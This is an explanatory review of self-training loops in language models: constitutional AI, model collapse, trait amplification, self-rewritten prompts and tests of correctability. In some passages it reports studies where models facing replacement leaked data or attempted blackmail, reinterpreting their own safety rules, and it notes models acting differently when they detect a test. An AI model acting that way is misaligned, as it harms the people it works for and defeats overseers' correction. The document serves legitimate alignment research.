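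Training went smoothly. The model learned to rank 68 percent of the pairs correctly, and its entropy fell only from 1.20 to 1.14. But the project had no matching run on uncleaned data, and it used almost twice as many preference pairs as the original. It also reports no tests of the finished model's harmlessness, helpfulness or repetition. The original collapse appeared in the model's answers, so smooth training curves don't show that cleaning prevented it.

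### How a short text can select values

Sixteen principles contain very little information compared with a model's training data. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, proposes that they work by selecting values the model already has. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the second stage above.) In this theory, pretraining stores human values as directions in the model's internal representations, but they have little effect on its writing. A constitution activates one of these directions when the model judges, and training on the judgments makes that direction influence its writing too.

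Young makes this precise with a linear model. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that represents an answer to a prompt. Three directions matter:

- $v^*$ measures true safety. An answer's safety is $S=h\cdot v^*+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the part of safety that the representation misses.
- $w$ describes what the model tends to write. An answer's log-probability is $h\cdot w$ plus a constant for each prompt.
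- $v_c$ is the direction that the constitution activates. The judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $\sigma\big((h_1-h_2)\cdot v_c\big)$.

The judge's implicit reward is $h\cdot v_c$. Putting this into the general solution for a KL penalty gives a simple rule for the new writing direction:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1}{\beta}\,v_c$$

In Young's example, the first number in each direction is safety and the second is everything else. The model starts with $w=(0.1,\,0.995)$, so its writing is almost unrelated to safety. With $\beta=1$, a good and a bad constitution have these effects:

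| Direction the constitution activates | New writing direction | Alignment with safety before | Alignment with safety after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.31) | (1.05, 1.305) | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.7, 1.595) | 0.10 | −0.40 |

Alignment here is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so 1 means identical and −1 means opposite. The bad constitution leaves the model less safe than it was before training. Young argues that this could happen by accident, for instance if principles about authenticity or not being preachy activate a harmful direction. That risk is untested, and Bai and colleagues saw better behavior after rewording principles to make the model less preachy.

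A direction that points slightly toward safety can also make the model less safe. For small updates, the change in safety is proportional to $v^*\cdot\Sigma v_c$, where $\Sigma$ describes how features vary together in the model's answers. Suppose a principle rewards safety a little and friendliness much more, with $v_c=(0.3,\,0.95)$. If the two features have equal variance and a correlation of −0.5, the change is proportional to $0.3-0.5\times0.95=-0.175$. Safety falls because the model's friendlier answers tend to be less safe.

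The theory also predicts a ceiling. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between true safety and the best estimate that the model's representations allow, and let $\sigma_S$ be the standard deviation of safety across answers. If a perfect judge picks the safer of two random answers, the average gain is $\sigma_S/\sqrt\pi$, or $0.56\,\sigma_S$. The best possible constitution achieves only $\rho$ times that, so the loss is at least

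$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

With $\rho=0.8$, the gain is $0.45\,\sigma_S$, and better wording can't raise it. Larger models probably represent values more accurately. That would fit an earlier experiment that Young cites, in which Google's larger PaLM 2 models gave more useful feedback.

The theory explains why a short text can have a large effect, but Young assumes that a suitable constitution activates a direction close to true safety. A developer would need to know whether a particular constitution does this, and the theory can't predict from the wording which direction it will activate. The paper reports no new experiments, and its best support comes from earlier research that found a direction controlling refusals in models that had not yet had safety training.

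### The same words, read differently

The argument for a constitution is that it supplies human input, which a model lacks when it simply rewards itself. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that this input can matter a great deal. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different specification, a text describing how a model should behave. Both specifications included the same cheese preferences, but one attributed them to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

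The case against relying on a constitution is that the model can't change the constitution's words but can change the verdicts it draws from them, so a constitution isn't outside evidence in the way that an answer key is. Sometimes the words don't even determine which answer is better. In Zhang's replication, a user asked about the most effective bank robbers in history. One answer was a refusal because the research would take too long, and the other was that robbery was a serious crime that nobody should celebrate. GPT-4o had to choose the less harmful answer in terms of toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, though neither obviously had any of these. It chose the first, which is the kind of evasive reply that Bai and colleagues wanted to eliminate.

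Young writes that when each newly trained model becomes the next judge, the model's writing comes to align with the direction the constitution activates, as long as that direction stays the same. In the good example above, with the reference policy updated each round, alignment with safety rises from 0.10 to 0.92 after ten rounds. But the writing direction also becomes about ten times as long, which makes the policy much more certain. At the start, an answer one unit further along that direction than another is 2.7 times as likely. After ten rounds, it is about 34,000 times as likely. So even a constitution that the model reads correctly every time doesn't prevent mode collapse.

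The other possibility is that training changes which direction the constitution activates. Suppose the direction starts 18 degrees from true safety, as in the good example, and each round turns it another 15 degrees away. If the differences between answers are spread evenly in all directions, the judges compare as follows:

| Round | Agreement with the previous judge | Agreement with the first judge | Alignment with safety |
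|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 92% | 83% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 92% | 75% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 92% | 67% | 0.21 |
| 6 | 92% | 58% | −0.05 |

By the sixth round, training makes the model slightly less safe, even though the constitution has not changed since the first. A check that compares each judge only with its predecessor, as CREAM does, would show the same high agreement every time.

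The amount of turning in this example is invented, but the grading in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* shifted under unchanged instructions, and a changing judge harmed the answers in the safety experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Neither experiment used a constitution. The direct test would be to have successive models judge the same answers under the same principle, and none of the constitutional experiments described here did this.

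Models can misread rules after a single round of training. Li and colleagues tested models as email agents that discover they may be replaced and can prevent it by causing harm, for example by leaking company data. Some models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify the harmful act. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 20 percent when the specification contained only rules, 12 percent when it also had detailed subrules, and 2 percent when it explained the reasons for the rules. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 percent. Adding detail to the specification, especially reasons, seems to make such reinterpretation less common.

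### How Claude's constitution enters training

Anthropic moved in the same direction in January 2026, when it replaced Claude's list of separate principles with a document that explains the reasons behind them. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, put its length at 20,000 words and discuss its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can use those conversations and rankings to train later versions. Anthropic asked earlier Claude models for comments while writing the document and plans to keep revising it. Both the document and the model that interprets it can therefore change from one generation to the next.

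Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give the most detailed account of the training. It has three parts:

- The model trains on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well.
- It trains on conversations that demonstrate responses in line with the constitution.
- It goes through reinforcement learning in a varied set of situations.

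Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 generate one set of conversations by inventing a user with an ethical dilemma, drafting advice, then rewriting the advice with the relevant section of the constitution in view. This closely resembles the critique and revision of 2022. They trained Sonnet 4 on the results and tested it in fictional situations where it could pursue its goals through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 1 percent of tests with the full procedure and 19 percent without the final rewrite. This is strong evidence that a model can improve its own training data by consulting a constitution. It is consistent with the 2022 finding that critiques hardly mattered, because that experiment left out the critique but kept the rewrite.

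Training the model on examples of good behavior worked better when the examples included reasons. About 10,000 examples of Claude declining to misbehave in similar situations lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which Claude also discussed its values and ethics lowered it to about 3 percent. Selecting examples with Anthropic's preference model worked worse than selecting them with a prompted language model, probably because the preference model, like Claude, was a poor judge of these situations.

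In another experiment, the documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through a later run of reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness. This is little evidence about runs whose rewards conflict with the constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues say that keeping rewards consistent with it will require further methods. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so a model can describe the constitution's values more faithfully than it adopts them. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

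### Does adherence improve from one model to the next?

Anthropic now measures adherence to its constitution directly, and its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on this. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a third-party summary, an investigator model creates situations in which the constitution calls for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. The situations cover 40 areas of the constitution, and each transcript is scored from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. *Claude's Constitution*, from the same site, reports that Mythos Preview scored relatively low on the hard constraints, the constitution's few absolute prohibitions.

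Later models have mostly improved. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6, although it was less aligned overall than recent larger models. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 followed the constitution particularly closely.

These results are encouraging, but other parts of the training also changed between generations, so the constitution may not be responsible for the improvement. The scores also depend on how the scoring model interprets the constitution. If it learned its interpretation from the same training as the model it scores, both models' interpretations could drift together, and adherence would still look high.

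Anthropic's two accounts of the training omit several details that would help outsiders judge this risk. They don't specify which model ranks the responses for each new generation, or whether that model stays frozen during reinforcement learning. They also don't give the weight of the constitutional rankings relative to human preferences and other rewards, or the share of the final training data that Claude wrote.

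## Do a model's values drift, settle or lock in over many rounds?

The outcome depends mostly on how one round feeds into the next. When a fresh copy of a language model trains on its predecessor's unselected answers, an implanted trait usually fades or stays level. When a judge selects the answers, the trait moves toward whatever the judge favors, and it can keep growing if each round continues from the previous round's weights. A model that only rewrites its own instructions often changes the wording but tends to keep its existing values. Hardly any of these experiments test whether a later correction would fail, so the evidence is much stronger for drift than for lock-in.

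### Copying answers without choosing among them

Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers about medicines refer the reader to a doctor. Developers sample 100 answers, train a fresh model to imitate them, sample 100 answers from that model, and so on. No judge prefers either kind of answer, so the share stays at 40 percent on average. But the share in a single sample typically differs from the model's by about five points, the next model learns the sample's share, and nothing pulls it back toward 40 percent. If every model copies its sample exactly, the share eventually reaches 0 or 100 percent and stays there, with a 40 percent chance of ending at 100.

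This is a simple case of *model collapse*, in which generative models lose information about the original data because they train on their predecessors' output. The standard account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as the point where a model always produces the same token.

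Adding original data to every round's training set pulls the model back toward that data. Suppose the developers add the same ten original answers to every set of 100 new ones, and four of the ten refer to a doctor. The share of new answers that refer to a doctor then fluctuates around 40 percent, usually within about ten points, and can't get stuck at 0 or 100 percent.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect of keeping the original data. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of stories of the same size, and then trained a fresh model for the next generation. The error on held-out stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

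They explain the difference with a series of linear models, in which every generation adds some error of its own. If new data replace old data, each generation adds the same amount, so the total after 100 generations is 100 times the first addition. If data accumulate, the newest batch is only $1/i$ of the training set in generation $i$, and it adds about $1/i^2$ as much error. The total then stays below

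$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

times the first addition. A larger training set is not enough by itself. If generation $i$ trains on $i$ times as much data but all of it is new, the additions shrink only as $1/i$, and their sum grows without limit.

Researchers disagree about how widely this result applies, partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded, even if the model gets worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulation can leave the last model worse than one trained only on real data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation on pictures of faces, it preserved large differences such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which models collapsed even when trained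 on a mixture of real and synthetic data, and work that found accumulation only delays collapse.

The amount of original data also matters. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability requires a high enough share of real data. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), small fixed shares have not been enough, and the amount of human data needed is still unknown. The medicine example makes the problem look easier than it is, because ten answers can represent a choice between two options but not thousands of rare facts and styles.

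### Does an implanted trait grow?

Losing variety is different from gaining a particular value. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, asked whether a trait grows when models train on text from a predecessor that has it. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They implanted seven traits:

- a mystical, effusive tone, which they call "bliss"
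- superstitious optimism, or "lucky"
- sycophancy
- hopelessness
- misanthropy
- misalignment, in the form of reckless financial advice
- pessimism about Nvidia's stock

Roe and colleagues first trained a model on a small set of examples of one trait. This seed model then answered ordinary requests for advice, and they trained the next model on its answers. In the standard version, every cycle started again from the initial model, before its training on the trait, so only the text carried the trait forward. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth cycle or later.

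| What each cycle trained on | Where it started | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | Initial model | Mostly faded or stayed level |
| Free-form documents | Initial model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Free-form documents | Previous model | No significant growth |
| Preference pairs, with DPO | Initial model | Mostly stayed level |
| Preference pairs, with DPO | Previous model | Often grew |

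With chat answers, whether a trait grew depended on small details. The "lucky" trait grew in two runs that used 24 seed examples, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. With more data, traits tended to persist rather than grow, and the "bliss" trait lasted at least 20 cycles.

Roe and colleagues then repeated the chat settings in which a trait had grown. When they kept the seed model and changed only the later random choices, the trait grew in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, it grew in only one of 170 runs. Growth is less fragile than this second result suggests, because retraining on so few seed examples often failed to implant the trait at all.

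When a trait grew, it usually damaged the writing as well. In one run, the lucky score approached its maximum because the answers had turned into strings of lucky emojis. Such damage makes runaway traits easier to notice, but it doesn't protect against a harmful trait that persists without growing.

### When each round continues from the last

The exception was DPO when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. The lucky and bliss traits grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. In most of the lucky runs, the answers stayed coherent and the model's next-token probabilities spread out at first. So the trait grew without mode collapse, although sentences became much shorter.

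A little arithmetic shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a model shows the trait in 12 percent of its answers, and one cycle of DPO adds 1 to the log-odds of showing it:

| Cycle | Continuing from the previous model | Restarting from the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 88% | 27% |

Training that continues from the previous cycle's model adds each cycle's change to the earlier ones, whereas training that restarts from the original model repeats the same change. In both versions, the reference policy is the model at the start of the cycle. When training continues, the reference therefore moves along with the trait, which weakens the KL penalty over time, as it did with majority votes.

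Roe and colleagues found no significant growth in the trait when they continued training from the previous weights using only imitation of documents. The trait grew when they also trained the model to prefer new answers over old ones in every comparison. They fixed this preference in advance instead of having a model judge the pairs, so the experiment shows what a consistent bias would do, but not whether a model's own grades contain one. It also used small datasets and single-turn questions, so a commercial training run might behave differently.

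### How a judge's preference moves a trait

When a judge does choose which answers to keep, its choices can shift the average of a trait. Suppose a model writes six answers to a question about money, and two of them recommend a gamble. The trait's average is 2/6, or 33 percent. If the judge keeps one gambling answer and one cautious one, the average among the kept answers is 50 percent. A model that imitates the kept answers should then recommend a gamble about half the time.

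Breeders use the same reasoning to predict how a herd will change. For a model, the forecast is roughly

$$\text{next value}\approx\text{current value}+\text{spread}\times\text{agreement}$$

Spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidate answers, and agreement is the correlation between the trait and the judge's preferences. Their product needs no extra factor when the judge keeps two answers out of six, because that factor would be close to 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best two of six average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean.

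Suppose a model gambles in 40 percent of its answers. The spread is $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6}=0.49$. With an agreement of 0.3, the forecast share for the next round is $0.40+0.49\times0.3=0.55$, or 55 percent. If the agreement stays the same, the forecasts for the following three rounds are 70, 83 and 95 percent. With an agreement of −0.3, the forecast falls to 25 percent after one round and 12 percent after two. If every answer gambles, the spread is zero, and even a judge that gives gambling very low scores can't change the model by choosing among its answers.

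A short project tested whether the average of the kept answers predicts a model's value in the next round. It used Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, which had learned either to favor risky gambles or to describe their own coding habits as insecure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction had a mean error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. Measurements from the first round alone predicted the final value with an error of 0.118, compared with 0.431. The forecast is useful, but the runs were short and covered only two traits.

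The largest source of error was that agreement, the correlation between a judge's preferences and a trait, changed during training. It can change even when the preferences stay fixed, because it depends on which answers are available. For example, a judge that likes clear reasoning may favor the gambling answers at first because they happen to be better reasoned. Once training has made every answer well reasoned, the judge may choose on some other ground, such as caution, and the agreement turns negative. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, such changes increased the trait in some models and reduced it in others, so a single run is weak evidence of the direction in which a loop tends to move a model.

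Two interventions fit the rule, though the evidence for each comes from one run. Adding answers from the original model to a collapsed pool restored its spread, and the trait began to move again. In a run where the trait had risen nearly to its maximum, replacing the judge with a procedure that always chose the least risky answers reversed the rise, so that model had drifted far but had not locked in.

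Selection by people works the same way. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an image model retrained on selected outputs produced more and more airplanes, the class that the simulated users liked best. Mixing in real pictures moved the model's outputs back toward the distribution of real pictures, but a limited number of them did not offset hostile selection.

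### When a model rewrites its own instructions

A model can also change its behavior without changing its weights, by rewriting its *system prompt*, the standing instructions it reads before each conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, ran this loop 54 times with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared it was finished. In a third of the runs the goal was a better version of the model, in a third it was a happier one, and in a third there was no goal.

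Stroganov tracked four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) by searching the prompts for related words. In 22 of the 54 runs, the words for at least one value disappeared from one version to the next. Claude models tended to shorten their prompts, which removed some of these words. One run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with only eight words, "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together," and none for helpfulness or uncertainty. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro instead kept replacing one set of value words with another.

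Final prompts from two runs of the same model were still more alike than final prompts from different models. Stroganov measured this by dividing the number of values that two prompts shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. Five of the models were still available to test without their rewritten prompts. Each one's final prompts were closer to the values it named without any prompt than to the values that other models named.

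This is some evidence that the models return to values from their earlier training, but weak evidence about what would happen if their weights changed too. In Stroganov's loop, the same trained model reads and revises every version of the prompt, so a bad revision can't damage the model that has to repair it. Self-rewarding lacks that protection because each round of training changes the model that judges the next round.

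Whether a prompt keeps or drops a word also doesn't reliably show whether the model's behavior has changed. One GPT-4o run went through 101 versions of its prompt without stopping. Stroganov had GPT-4o compare answers written under successive versions from its runs, showing each pair in both orders. In all 20 comparisons, its choice changed when the order was reversed. The prompts had kept changing, but the model could not reliably tell the resulting answers apart.

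### When people and models learn from each other

The loops described so far treat human preferences as fixed, but people may adopt views from the models that learn from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this feedback can leave a whole population confident in a false belief that new evidence hardly changes.

In their mathematical model, $N-1$ people estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements and also consults an AI, which combines everyone's current beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Every trip from the AI to the people and back then multiplies the weight of old evidence by

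$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the factor is 0.81. Each piece of evidence is eventually counted about five times, but early and late evidence gain equally, so the estimates still approach the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21. After 50 trips an early measurement counts nearly 14,000 times, and new measurements can't catch up. Qiu and colleagues prove that above a factor of 1 the estimates almost surely fail to converge to the truth. (Their theorem as printed refers to people's private averages, which always converge to the truth, so it must mean the combined beliefs.)

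They call this a relatively weak condition, since 100 people and weights just above 0.1 are enough. But they note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 among all the people, the factor is $\lambda_2$. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than its stated confidence warrants, which is a much stronger condition.

Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority. The simulated people didn't know that the authority only summarized their own views. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulation presented no new evidence, so it didn't test whether the beliefs had become hard to correct.

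Qiu and colleagues also analyzed WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the messages people wrote. Over time, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. Among individual heavy users, variety fell in all six versions of the analysis, but the fall was statistically significant in only two. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other events could explain these changes. Less variety in what people type also doesn't show that their beliefs have locked in.

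Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that if people select a model's training data while its outputs shape their taste, an option with an early lead eventually takes over. They also prove that mixing in enough reference data from outside the loop leaves a single stable outcome, wherever the process starts.

Such a threshold appears even in a simple example where a model writes in two styles and people choose between two samples at a time. When the samples differ in style, the chance that people prefer a given style equals its current share of the model's output. A style with a 60 percent share then makes up 65 percent of the chosen texts, and its share keeps growing as the model is trained on them over many rounds. If 20 percent of the training data instead comes from an outside source that contains both styles equally,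 the share stops growing at 85 percent. If more than a third comes from that source, any lead disappears. Smoothing has a similar effect in simple models of collapse, where a small amount limits the dominant option and a larger amount removes its advantage.

### Could repeated curation improve a model instead?

Repeatedly training a model on its own judgments can entrench bad ones, but it might also reinforce good ones. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes training a model, having it remove documents that violate a written constitution, training a new model on the rest, and repeating the process. A model trained on fewer harmful documents might recognize subtler violations, so each round of filtering could improve on the last.

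Young proves that the filtering must stop, because each pass only removes documents and their number is finite. It stops when the model trained on the remaining documents accepts all of them. If every pass removes a fraction $p$ of the remaining harmful text, the share left after $n$ passes is $(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.5$, three passes leave 12.5 percent.

The proof's weak point is its assumption that each pass finds the same fraction of what remains. A second pass with the same blind spots removes nothing, as with a self-rewarding judge whose verdicts never change. Repetition helps only if later models detect things that earlier ones missed. Young reports no experiments, and says the proof guarantees that the collection of text will be self-consistent but not that it will match human values.

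The same procedure can make a model worse. Pope, in a research agenda on AI systems that improve other AI systems, describes a model that is slightly biased against a group of people and removes "factually implausible" texts. It discards favorable texts about the group a little more often than hostile ones, so the next model learns from a more hostile collection. If the two kinds start out equally common and each pass removes 10 percent of the favorable texts and 5 percent of the hostile ones, 63 percent of the remaining texts are hostile after ten passes, even if the bias never grows.

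Young argues that people can oversee curation because documents are easier to read than a network's weights. That is an advantage, but a sample of the final collection would not reveal a bias in what the model removed, since each remaining text might look acceptable. Reviewers would also have to read a sample of the removed texts. Young suggests recording every model's score for every document, which would show whether the models' interpretation of the constitution shifts while its text stays the same.

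### Testing whether a value can still be corrected

A stable good value and a locked-in error can look the same because both persist from round to round. One way to tell them apart is to give the model a good reason to change and see whether it does.

Amaral and Aschheim (2025), in *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, propose several measures of persistence. One records how much a model's probability of refusing a request varies under different prompts that try to steer it:

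$$\mathrm{RE}=1-2\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\,|p_s-\bar p|\,\big]$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability of refusal under prompt $s$, and $\bar p$ is the average. If four prompts give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.2. A model that always refuses and a model that never refuses both score 1, so a high score shows that the behavior is steady but not that it is good.

Another of their measures comes closer to measuring lock-in. It is the smallest change, in KL divergence, that fine-tuning must make to a model to reverse one of its refusals. They propose this measure but report no results for it. They instead trained four small models to act as a cautious scientist. In one, steadiness jumped from about 47 to 64 percent within 20 steps and then drifted back toward its starting level by step 75, so a sudden rise in steadiness does not prove lock-in.

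A practical test would measure resistance to good corrections and bad ones separately:

1. Before the loop starts, the developers choose judgments to follow. Some are facts they can check, such as the value of 48 − 12 × 3. Others are rules that they have the authority to change, such as when to refer readers to a doctor.
2. Every few rounds, they give a copy of the model pressure without reasons, such as a user who keeps insisting or falsely claims to be a developer. In separate conversations, they give it sound evidence or an authorized new rule.
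3. They train another copy on a fixed set of corrected examples, say 200, and test it on new cases. They do the same with the starting model for comparison.
4. They return the corrected copy to the loop for several rounds, to see whether its own grading brings back the old judgment.

| Response to baseless pressure | Response to evidence or an authorized correction | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
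| Stays the same | Changes | Stable and correctable |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Possibly locked in |
| Changes | Changes | Easily led |
| Changes | Stays the same | Unreliable, and responding to the wrong things |

Training on corrected examples is important to the test because a model may fail to follow a new rule given in a conversation yet learn it easily from 200 examples. In that case, the old preference is hard to change through instructions but isn't locked in. The examples also supply the right answers directly, without which a correction could fail merely because the model almost never produces a right answer for the judge to reward.

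The trend across rounds matters more than any single score. If the same 200 correction examples change the model's judgment on 90 percent of new cases in round 1 but only 20 percent in round 20, the preference has become much harder to correct. Developers should also check unrelated judgments, because a correction that changes all of those too has mostly damaged the model.

The test doesn't measure whether a correction is right, so a model that accepts a bad new rule from its developers still passes. A model that recognizes the test may also respond differently than it would in ordinary use, a problem Amaral and Aschheim raise for such measurements generally. Mixing test cases with ordinary requests would reduce that risk but not remove it.
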